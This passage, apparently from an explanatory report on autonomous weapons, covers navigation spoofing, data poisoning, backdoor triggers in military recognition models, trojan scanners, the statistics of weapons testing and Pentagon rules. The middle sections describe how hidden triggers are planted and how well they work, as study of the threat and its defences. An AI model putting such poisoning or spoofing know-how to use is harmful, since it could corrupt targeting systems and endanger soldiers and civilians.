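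Receivers can also look for physical signs of a fake. Real signals come from satellites across the sky, while false ones often come from a single place. The method in the 2025 paper on antenna orientations therefore looks for signals whose strengths change together in an unnatural way, and it needs no special antenna. Drones in a swarm could also compare positions. If two drones are 200 metres apart but their receivers report the same position, something is wrong. A majority vote would miss this error because all the receivers would agree.

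### Inertial navigation

An inertial system measures the weapon's own acceleration and rotation and adds up the movements since launch. It receives no outside signal, so there is nothing to jam or spoof. But small errors accumulate. On a short flight, a constant error *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about

½*at*²

after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the weapon is wrong by about 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A cheaper sensor with ten times the error is off by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

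Inertial navigation is therefore most useful as a check on the satellite fix. After ten minutes, the better sensor would expose an 800-metre shift, but the cheaper one might not, because the shift is less than half its possible error. An enemy can exploit this by moving the false position gradually. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which recommends comparing satellite fixes with inertial and camera data, calls such stealthy attacks difficult to detect.

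### Matching camera images to maps

A drone can also compare the ground below with stored satellite images and take the best match as its position. This method needs no radio signal, and its error does not grow with time. But open sea offers nothing to match, and rows of similar houses or fields can produce a good match in the wrong place. Changes to the ground since the satellite image was taken can also make matching harder, whether they come from snow, harvests, bombing or deliberate alteration by an enemy.

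Searching a larger area increases the expected number of false matches. A square kilometre contains 10,000 possible positions at a spacing of 10 metres. If each wrong position has a 0.1% chance of matching better than the true one, about ten will do so. If the inertial system narrows the search to a square 100 metres wide, only 100 positions remain, and the expected number of wrong positions that match better falls to 0.1. But if the software centres this square on a satellite fix that is 800 metres off, the true position is not among the candidates, and the best match must be wrong.

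Image matching also means that a drone relies on its camera both to navigate and to recognise targets. Fog may disable both functions at once, whereas a satellite receiver would keep working. An outdated map can give the drone the wrong location, just as an old target record misled planners about the school in Minab.

Designers must decide what a weapon with several navigation aids does when the aids disagree. The 2026 survey proposes that drones reduce their autonomy or change the mission when they suspect spoofing. For an armed drone over a populated area, breaking off the attack is the safer rule. But an enemy can then stop attacks by making the aids disagree, even with false signals too crude to steer the drone.

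## Tampering with training data and software before deployment

An enemy can also interfere with a weapon years before anyone launches it, by altering the images engineers use to train its recognition model or the code they install. The weapon may then attack the wrong object or ignore the right one, even if its sensors work perfectly and nobody sends it a false signal.

### What an enemy could alter along the data chain

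*The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), a UNIDIR primer for non-technical readers, divides the handling of military data into creation, collection, organisation and use. An enemy can interfere at any of these stages.

Data creation begins when a sensor records something, and the enemy controls part of what a drone films over enemy territory. During collection, people or programs choose what to keep, so an enemy can leave misleading material for them to find, or break into the storage and add, change or delete files. Organising the data includes labelling it, and Kostopoulos gives the example of a cyber attack that changes labels so that a model recognises ambulances and hospitals as valid military targets. In another of her examples, the tampering takes effect during use, when an attacker has changed the amount of heat that triggers a strike.

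She defines data poisoning as omitting, replacing or adding data to corrupt a model. Omission may be the hardest to notice, since it leaves no altered file to examine. If someone deletes every picture of an ambulance in snow, the engineers may think nobody took any. Theft is also a threat, because a stolen training set helps an enemy predict how a weapon will react and choose which link to attack.

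### Poisoning that makes a model less accurate

Tampering, like mislabelling, does most harm when it follows a pattern, and the usual test may then miss it.

Scharf, Trenti and colleagues demonstrated this in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), using radar images of eight vehicle types from the MSTAR collection. They added faint noise to the background of every image, with a different pattern for each vehicle type. The noise was barely visible, but the model learned to rely on it. It correctly classified 99.86% of 2,840 test images with the same noise, but only 82.18% of the original versions. A model trained on untouched images scored 99.05%, so the tampered model looked slightly better than the sound one until it was tested on clean images.

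This was an extreme case, because the researchers altered every image. They also found a way to expose the tampering without clean data. In a second trial, they changed only one background pixel per image. That pixel stood out when they calculated how much each pixel contributed to the model's decisions. But they used a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics that makes this calculation exact. For ordinary neural networks, the simplest protection is a set of test images from a source the enemy could not have reached.

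### Hidden triggers

Clean test images do not help if the poisoned model errs only when it sees a trigger, such as a particular marking. Researchers call this a backdoor or a Trojan. The enemy arranges the training data so that the training program lowers two losses together:

loss on ordinary images with correct labels + *λ* × loss on images with the trigger and the enemy's chosen label

The number *λ* sets the weight of the second task. A large model can usually learn both tasks, because the trigger indicates which one applies. On images without the trigger, the model then behaves much as it would have without the poisoning.

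Let *a* be the model's accuracy on ordinary images, *s* the share of images with the trigger that it gets wrong, and *q* the share of test images that contain the trigger. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*(1 − *s*)

Testers who don't know the trigger have no images of it, so *q* is zero and the score equals *a*, whatever *s* is. A larger test measures *a* more precisely but gives no information about *s*. The trigger could turn up by accident, but if one ordinary image in a million resembles it, a test of 10,000 images has a 1% chance of including one. For a model with 95% accuracy, that image would add one mistake to about 500 others.

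*ODPure* (2026) distinguishes three effects that a trigger can have on software that locates and labels objects. The software can mislabel an object, fail to report it, or report one that isn't there. In a weapon, the first error could cause a bus to be labelled a rocket launcher. The second could hide a real launcher, or people whose presence should stop an attack. The third could send a munition into an empty field or a house. *BadDet* (2022), an early study of such attacks, counts an object as vanished once its confidence score falls below 0.5.

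### What the experiments found

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, planted a trigger in a model that recognises ten types of vehicle in MSTAR radar images. Ten participants trained the model jointly. Each kept its own images and sent only its model changes to a central server, which combined them. Allies might train a model this way to avoid sharing secret images. Some participants were malicious and added the trigger, a small bright pattern, to some of their images. The table compares ordinary averaging of the changes with a defence the researchers designed.

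| Share of the malicious participants' images altered | Accuracy on clean images, no defence | Trigger success, no defence | Accuracy on clean images, with defence | Trigger success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 88.7% | 95.7% | 91.0% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 85.3% | 97.3% | 88.9% | 8.9% |

Because honest participants altered nothing, the poisoned share of all training images was smaller than the percentages in the first column. In another part of the study, where the settings may have differed, the model reached 95.0% accuracy without an attack. Engineers might notice a fall from 95% to 91% if they had an untampered model for comparison, but without one they could easily blame difficult images. Altering 30% instead of 10% raised trigger success by about nine points but lowered ordinary accuracy by another six, so a careful attacker has reason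 to alter little.

Experiments on photographs needed even fewer altered images and barely changed the test score. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tested six network designs trained on CIFAR-10, the same small photographs that RAND used. With 1% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked at least 92% of the time in every design, and accuracy on clean images changed by at most about half a percentage point, sometimes rising. With 0.1% poisoned (50 of 50,000 images), the success rate ranged from 0.4% to 87% depending on the design. An enemy who cannot test the finished model would not know which of these results to expect.

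Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, poisoned 5% of a large public set of photographs to attack an object detector, and the trigger they planted succeeded more than 92% of the time. They changed no labels, so checking for wrong labels would not have revealed the attack. In *AnywhereDoor* (2024), planting triggers lowered six detectors' average precision on clean images by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

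The trigger in the radar study existed only in image files. In the field, an enemy would have to reproduce it with a reflector or a transmitter. *FIGhost* (2025) describes early digital triggers as difficult to use in the physical world, where the surroundings easily disturb them. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), a trigger designed for changing size and viewing conditions worked more than 80% of the time in most tests, but physical triggers borrowed from research on simpler image classifiers had no effect on the detector. These results make hidden triggers on vehicles plausible, but the experiments were very different from a trial with a military sensor at combat range.

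### How tampered data or models could get into a weapon

In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to plant these triggers.

Attackers can tamper with public training data. Large image collections are sometimes spread over many web domains, some of which expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can replace its files, and developers who trust the collection will download the replacements. Public collections presumably contain few useful pictures of missile launchers, but engineers often take a model that someone else trained on general photographs and train it further on military ones. BadNets, an early experiment, showed that a trigger can survive this second round of training. An armed force could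 therefore inherit a trigger from the original model even if nobody tampered with its own images.

Kostopoulos expects enemies to target contractors and research institutes as well as the armed forces. Insiders can tamper with a model without having to break in. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. Using outside computing services adds to the risk. Security researchers gained access to customers' private material through weaknesses at SAP and Hugging Face, two companies that host other organisations' models.

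Attackers can also tamper with training data and software through updates after a weapon has entered service. The US Army's plan to let soldiers and developers adjust models in the field would increase the number of people and computers that could introduce bad data. When participants retrain a model together, as in the radar study, the central server never receives their images and so cannot inspect them.

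An enemy can also plant misleading training data without touching a computer. In a hypothetical case, an army might paint the same mark on its unarmed supply trucks for months while the other side's drones film them. Analysts would label the trucks correctly, and a model retrained on the pictures might learn to associate the mark with supply trucks. The army could then disguise its rocket launchers with the same mark. It could not be sure that the pictures would enter the training set or that the model would rely on the mark. But according to Reese and colleagues, spammers have done something similar to Gmail's filter by gradually shifting what it treats as unwanted mail. Rapid retraining, which helped Maven adapt to Ukraine, leaves less time to check where new images came from.

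### Breaking into the weapon's own software

An enemy with access to a weapon's code does not need to poison its training data. Vignard warns in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UNIDIR, 2017) that any weapon that runs on software is open to attack or manipulation. Commercial hardware and software are a particular concern because a supplier may have left a backdoor in them, deliberately or by mistake. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded from a 2014 review that nearly all the US systems tested had significant vulnerabilities to cyber attack. The review covered conventional weapons, but Vignard sees no reason why autonomous ones would be immune.

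Autonomy makes an intrusion harder to notice. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link cannot report that someone has altered its software, and operators used to a learning system's surprising but sensible choices have less reason to be suspicious when it behaves oddly. The longer the drone stays out, the more time an enemy has to find and use a weakness. If its makers discover the weakness first, they may be unable to repair the software remotely, recall the drone or shut it down.

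As with a coding error, one weakness can affect every weapon that runs the same software. Using different programs in different weapons would limit the damage, but Vignard points out that they may interact in unexpected ways, and testing them together is difficult and expensive. One successful attack could also lead an armed force to ground a whole class of weapons, including those that were not attacked, while investigators tried to find out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human mistake or an enemy.

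Digital signatures offer good protection against code altered after the manufacturer approved it, because they let a weapon check that its software is exactly the approved version and reject any other. They don't protect against a poisoned model, because the trigger was already in the model when the manufacturer signed it.

### Finding and removing triggers

TrojAI focused on examining finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data. Research teams submitted scanners, which are programs that estimate whether a model contains a trigger. Testers ran the scanners on mixtures of clean and tampered models, and two methods performed best.

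Testers can use weight analysis to look for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without showing it any images. The method is fast and works best on small models, when testers can compare them with models known to be clean or tampered with. In large models, the traces of a trigger become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger and was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions. In its basic form, the scanner searches, for each label *k*, for a pattern *δ* that

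minimises the average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *k*) over many images *x*, plus a penalty for the size of *δ*

The defender searches for these patterns much as an attacker computes an adversarial patch. If a nine-pixel pattern can make the model label any image a "bus", while every other label takes at least a hundred pixels, the defender has reason to suspect a planted trigger for "bus". Comparing pattern sizes is less useful if the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image or an everyday object, because neither is a small pattern.

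Everyday objects are less reliable triggers than patches, however. In a model that researchers had deliberately poisoned for a competition in 2024, patches stuck onto images worked 92% to 98% of the time, while natural objects such as forks and doughnuts worked only 18% to 43% of the time. One TrojAI team entered a method that reconstructs triggers as pictures, and in the competition's survey 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. From the team's pictures, 85% identified the fork but only 3% identified the apple, which is worse than guessing. Soldiers given these pictures could look out for the fork but would hardly know to look out for the apple.

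A less reliable trigger can still be useful to an enemy, since a trigger that works a third of the time could save a third of the enemy's vehicles. It may also be harder to detect. In one TrojAI round, the four best scanners perfectly separated clean language models from tampered ones, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than chance. In another round, scanners lost very little accuracy on such models. Neither round involved image recognition, so the results for a weapon's camera could differ.

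Scanners also raise false alarms because models can develop similar weaknesses without tampering, for instance by associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". They are still worth fixing, because an enemy who discovers one can exploit it like a planted trigger. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. An armed force that checks two dozen clean models would get about one false alarm, which it could investigate. On a public site where one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, only about 2% of the flagged models would be tampered ones.

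Discarding a flagged model is safe but expensive, and the programme found no reliable way to repair one. Its methods could weaken a trigger, but defenders could not be certain they had removed it completely. Cleaning the training data has similar limits. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that uses verified examples to find poisoned images. When it was used to clean a set of small photographs in which 1% were poisoned, triggers still worked 13% to 46% of the time, depending on the attack. A rival method suppressed three of the four triggers further, but left a model that recognised only 46% to 55% of ordinary images. For a weapon, either result would be a poor substitute for training a new model on images of known origin.

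Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers in AI generally, not weapons in particular, are "not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly disclosed cases of tampering with models were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. When the programme's researchers scanned models from public sites, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Armed forces do not put their targeting models on such sites. They would have good reasons to keep quiet about a poisoned model, and an enemy with a working trigger would probably save it for a war.

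## What testing can and cannot show

A clean test record is the usual reason for trusting a weapon, and how much trust it justifies depends first on the number of trials. Suppose a weapon makes a wrong engagement with probability *p* in each trial. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

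*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the weapon errs less than 1% of the time. To claim less than one error in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials. Each error they observe raises the number.

| Errors observed | Upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed to show less than 1% | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
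|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 | 105,000 |

A weapon that errs once in 500 engagements has a 55% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error, so a short clean record does little to distinguish good weapons from mediocre ones. In Iraq in 2003, Patriots had at most about 2.5 million chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft and shot down two. To show beforehand that the error rate was that low, the Army would have needed more than 3.5 million clean trials. Large numbers of trials are expensive even when the weapon is cheap. If each trial uses up a $6,000 drone, 300 trials cost $1.8 million and 30,000 cost $180 million.

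Engineers can fairly object that the rule ignores what is already known about a weapon. If a new missile has the same seeker as an old one, the old one's record is evidence about the new one. Testers can also concentrate on the conditions they worry about. If fog makes up 10% of expected use, 300 clean trials in fog limit fog's contribution to the overall error rate to 0.1%. This approach doesn't cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

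### When trials resemble each other but not the war

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble use. Recorded images make it easy to run 30,000 trials, but images from one flight share the same light, ground and vehicles. If each flight supplies *m* images and the errors within a flight have a correlation of *ρ*, the images are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

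independent trials. With 100 flights of 300 images each and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 images are worth about 970 trials. A clean record then supports an error rate below 0.31%, not 0.01%.

Distribution shift breaks the second assumption. Suppose testers run 300 clean trials in clear weather and none in snow, and 20% of the fighting takes place in snow. The trials put no limit on the error rate in snow, so the overall rate could be as high as

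0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. It may perform badly in the tropics, even though its training covered them, because engineers who keep adjusting the model after each European trial gradually fit it to Europe.

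Repeated testing also produces lucky passes. A version that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. If a company puts 20 such versions through 300 fresh trials each, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A buyer who sees only that version's record will overestimate its reliability.

### When an enemy chooses the trial

A weapon with a low average error rate can still be vulnerable to deception. Suppose one possible disguise in 10,000 fools a weapon every time. Testers who pick disguises at random will need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding one that works. An enemy with a captured copy can run the same search and then keep using the disguise that worked, so the average rate indicates how long the search might take but is a poor guide to how often the weapon will err afterwards. An enemy who can use the weapon's model to compute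 a disguise needs far fewer tries.

*Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger's UNIDIR report on a 2025 conference, separates three kinds of test. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as its makers claim. Robustness testing checks whether it still performs acceptably on inputs unlike its training data, and security testing checks how well it resists deliberate attack. Each needs different expertise, and a good result in one does not replace the others. Afina and Mannsperger also report that an attacker may only want commanders to doubt the system and hesitate. A test that counts only wrong engagements would miss this effect.

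### What each method can find

| Method | Best at finding | A fault it might have caught | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review and formal checks | code that departs from its specification | the Patriot's two ways of calculating time | a wrong specification |
| Simulation | rare or dangerous combinations of known conditions | a launcher made ready while a false track is on screen | whatever the simulation leaves out |
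| Range trials | weaknesses of real sensors and recognition models | the Air Force program's poor results from overhead | conditions the range lacks |
| Red-team attack | inputs an enemy might choose | the Marines' cardboard box | tricks the team does not think of |
| Operational trials | misuse, and parts that work badly together | Patriot batteries left running for days | rare errors, since there are few trials |

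In a code review, a person reads the code and looks for mistakes. A formal check proves mathematically that a program has some property for every permitted input. Engineers might prove, for example, that no sequence of commands fires a missile after the operator has pressed "stop". Because a proof covers every case, it avoids the rule of three, the statistical limit on what a finite number of failure-free tests can show. But it proves only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. The Patriot's code correctly applied criteria that a Tornado jet happened to meet, and a formal check would have confirmed that the code matched its specification.

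Engineers can prove some things about trained models too. In the earlier example of a simple model with 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by up to 0.03 could lower the score for "tank" by at most 3. If the model gives "tank" a probability of 97% for a picture, the score can drop by 3 and "tank" will still be the most probable label, so no change within the limit can hide that tank. The proof applies only to that picture and that kind of change. It doesn't show how the model would label the tank with a tarpaulin over its turret. Such proofs are also much harder for large networks.

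AI is writing a growing share of code. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires AI-written code to go through the same or similar review as code written by people, and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If programmers produce code faster, reviewers will have more to check.

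A computer simulation can run a million engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. It can also cover combinations of conditions systematically. In the earlier example of ten conditions with five levels each, a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels from any two conditions at least once. This technique, called combinatorial testing, reliably finds faults that need two conditions to coincide, but it may miss faults that need three.

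The main objection to relying on simulation comes from experience with self-driving cars. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, argues that real-world driving was essential to uncover latent failures, which stay hidden until some situation triggers them. Programmers can simulate only what they have thought of or measured. Suppose one engagement in 500 involves something missing from the simulation, and the weapon fails in half of those cases. A million simulated runs without a failure would suggest an error rate below three in a million, but the real rate would be at least one in 1,000.

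Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, warns against relying only on simulation, though she does not reject it. She wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI and agree on common test procedures, and she prefers strict testing to an outright ban. The comparison with cars, if anything, understates how hard weapons are to test. Cars drive on public roads every day, and other road users rarely try to deceive them, while a weapon may first encounter real conditions in a war.

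Range trials test real sensors on real vehicles, in conditions such as dust. Testers know where each vehicle is, so they can count both misses and false alarms, which is often impossible in combat. But a range has one kind of terrain, a limited choice of enemy equipment and usually no civilians. Testers may therefore measure the detection rate well but learn little about the false alarms that matter most, such as mistaking a farm tractor or school bus for a target.

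A **red team** attacks a system as an enemy would. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, as when all eight Marines reached the DARPA robot. If the attack fails, that is weaker evidence of safety, because another team might try something else. In 2025 DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a standing red team for battlefield AI. The team is meant to combine physical disguises, computed patterns, electronic warfare and cyber attacks against AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones. A standing team can try a trick that worked on one weapon against the next, but it cannot easily find a hidden trigger, because only the enemy who planted the trigger knows what it is.

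In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in something like a real operation, so testers see how people misread displays or leave systems running too long. These trials help only if someone acts on the results. The Patriot's trouble with encrypted identification, for example, had shown up in many exercises before 2003, but nobody had fixed it.

### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests of hardware and software that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The 2012 version required testers to "ensure" this. Scharre (2023) called the new wording a softer requirement. It is softer, but it is also more accurate, because no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will perform.

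Jamming, spoofing, decoys and interference with suppliers all count as causes of failure under the directive, so testers can't set aside a wrong engagement just because an enemy caused it. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so two weapons with very different error rates could both comply. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it leaves minimum standards of reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering.

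Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles do not need this approval, but the testing rules still apply to them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), in force since December of that year, divides the data for a trained model into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers, who keep the fourth to themselves. This independent set must share no items with the others, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Keeping it secret is a good defence against models that pass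 by luck and engineers who, knowingly or not, fit a model to the test.

The manual also recommends measuring how closely the test data resemble the training data and the expected battlefield. Tests of a system's ability to survive attack must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model or extract information from it. Testers have to examine the complete weapon as well as the model, because compressing a model to fit a small onboard computer can change its outputs.

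The manual's rules are demanding, but they do not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The manual focuses on models trained with labelled examples because test methods for those are the most mature. A drone steered by a vision-language model, like the one researchers deceived with printed signs, would fall outside it. Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because its behaviour is unpredictable.

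The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025). In March 2026 it released a manual on cyber testing during development, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026). The office responsible for such testing acknowledges on its website, in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense), that the methods are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

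Britain has a broader directive, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises people. Directive 3000.09 leaves such software out unless it is part of a weapon system. Under JSP 936, project teams must match their checks to the risk and continue them throughout a system's life. A British program like Maven could fall under the same directive as a drone, but a directive that covers everything from office software to missiles has less room for detail on any of them.

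### A smaller test office and a push for speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work duplicated the work of others and slowed the delivery of weapons. The order did not end operational testing, because the armed services' own test organisations carry out most of the trials.

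Directive 3000.09 requires this office to approve test plans for major programmes, judge whether a weapon has met the standard, and direct how testers re-examine fielded weapons after changes. The manual also requires it to review requests for exceptions. The office's duties grew in December 2024, but it lost half its staff six months later, leaving fewer people to check test results independently.

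Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, as quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The memo counted test and evaluation among the obstacles to fast fielding, but it did not repeal Directive 3000.09. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

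According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one of the June memorandum's four pillars is removing barriers to rapid deployment, and another is making AI reliable and controllable. The law-firm site Mondaq reports that agencies must test AI systems for security and reliability. These aims conflict only when tests take longer than commanders are willing to wait, and the published excerpts do not specify which should then take priority.

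The Pentagon has serious arguments for moving quickly. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that the pace of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and officials will issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

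Delaying a weapon for testing can also lead to deaths. If a counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, six more months of testing would mean 12 more deaths. The tests are justified only if they prevent more than 12 deaths over the gun's service life, for example by revealing that it sometimes fires at friendly helicopters. But estimating how many deaths the tests would prevent requires some testing. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although early fielding mostly protects soldiers and false alarms may endanger civilians. Slow testing can also make a weapon less reliable, since an enemy may change its camouflage while testers are still examining a model trained on the old kind.

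In autumn 2026 the Pentagon proposed to use combat as evidence in judging autonomous systems. The leaders of Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September to speed up the adoption of such systems, wrote that new ones "will not be declared ready on paper". The project will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

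Combat reflects real use better than any test range, but errors there kill people, and many leave no usable record. After Kosovo, NATO investigators could not confirm a third of the reported strikes on armour. Testing may also lack independence. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Its staff will know the weapons well but will have a reason to read doubtful results favourably, a risk that a separate test office could reduce.

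### From trials to combat

There is little public evidence on how well trial results carry over to combat. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius loitering munitions in 2024, after its soldiers found that they crashed and failed to hit targets. The company replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly. The report does not separate recognition errors from jamming or mechanical faults, so it is better evidence about the whole weapon than about its software.

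Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures fewer than half of its targets is more relevant. But neither account gives success rates for both trials and combat, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. The firms and armed forces that hold the figures have commercial or military reasons to keep them private.

The Gettysburg shooting points to a different kind of gap in testing. Separate tests of IFF and of the network that merges radar tracks could not have revealed how the two would behave together on a busy night in the Red Sea. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments unsure how their weapons will perform in combat might be tempted to seek a conflict to test them, but they give no example of a government that has done so.

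### Testing again after an update

The rule of three applies only to the version of a weapon that was tested. When engineers retrain its recognition model, the earlier trials are, strictly speaking, evidence about the old model. According to the manual, even repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

Testers can recover much of the old evidence by running the new model on stored images, a procedure called regression testing. They should compare individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the old model got 100 of 10,000 images wrong and the new one gets 90 wrong, including 60 that the old one got right. The overall error rate has fallen, but soldiers who learned the old model's weak points now face 60 new errors. If five of those errors are ambulances reported as launchers, the update has arguably made the weapon worse.

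Engineers often update a model because the enemy or the surroundings have changed, but the stored images show the situation before the change. After the overnight retraining for Ukraine, a test on Afghan images could have shown whether the model had become worse at its old task, but not whether it could recognise tanks in snow.

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Later changes must be tested, with automated tools and simulation wherever feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. If an update adds a new operating state, such as a mode in which the weapon searches without a radio link, the test office can order separate trials of that state. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures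 differ substantially from those already approved.

The word "substantially" leaves room for judgement, and small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raises the false alarm rate by 10%, none may look substantial, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). Reviewers would see this increase if they compared each version with the one officials originally approved, rather than only with its predecessor.

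The counter-drone memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An engineer can often tell from the drawings whether a new bracket or battery is a material change, but testers may have to run the trials to find out whether retraining a model is one.

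## Limits on use, monitoring and human checks in the field

Some faults in an autonomous weapon will get past every test. Before launch, a commander can limit the damage these faults could cause by restricting what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often. During the mission, software can check for unfamiliar conditions, and a person can check the targets.

### What each limit contains

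The Red Cross has urged states to adopt limits of this kind. Restricting a weapon to one type of target, such as warships or air defence radars, reduces the number of harmless objects it could mistake for a target. The restriction also helps exclude objects whose status can change, like the bus in the Red Cross's example, but it does little against decoys that imitate the permitted type.

Limiting the area in which a weapon operates reduces the number of objects it examines. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, cutting the area to a tenth while keeping all 10 targets inside it lowers the number of false alarms from about 100 to 10 and raises the share of correct reports from 9% to 49%. A small area also makes it easier to keep the weapon in terrain like that of its tests. False satellite signals can shift the area, but fuel still limits the weapon's range. A munition that flies at 100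 km/h and carries fuel for ten minutes cannot hit anything more than about 17 kilometres from its launcher, whatever position its receiver reports.

Limiting how long a weapon operates contains errors that grow with time, such as the Patriot's clock error and the drift of inertial navigation. It also keeps the weapon from acting on outdated information. Suppose scouts report an empty road, and civilian cars arrive at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that the road is still empty after *t* hours is exp(−*t*/2), which is 92% after ten minutes and 5% after six hours. A separate timer or a small fuel load enforces the limit more reliably than the weapon's own clock, which a software fault could stop.

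Using a weapon only where there are no civilians makes its errors less harmful, though it doesn't prevent them. If a munition mistakes a rock for a tank in an empty desert, only the munition is wasted, whether the cause was fog, a computed pattern or a hidden trigger. But it is hard to know that an area is empty. The reconnaissance drone that missed five people in smoke would have shown the area as empty.

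### Why a cap on engagements works without knowing the cause

Suppose a force has 50 drones with the same software, and an undiscovered fault makes all of them attack the wrong kind of vehicle. If they attack together, there may be 50 wrong engagements. If the commander allows only five attacks before someone checks what the drones hit, there can be at most five. With *K* engagements allowed before a check, and at most *h* people killed in each,

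deaths before the first check ≤ *K* × *h*

This formula does not include the cause of the error or its probability, so the bound holds whether the error comes from a coding mistake, a poisoned model or an unforeseen enemy trick.

A cap on the number of engagements matters most when one fault can affect many drones at once. If each of 50 drones independently has a 1% chance of a wrong engagement, the average is half a wrong engagement, and more than three are very unlikely. If there is instead a 1% chance that a common fault affects all 50, the average is the same, but the result is either no wrong engagements or 50. A cap of five reduces that worst case from 50 to five.

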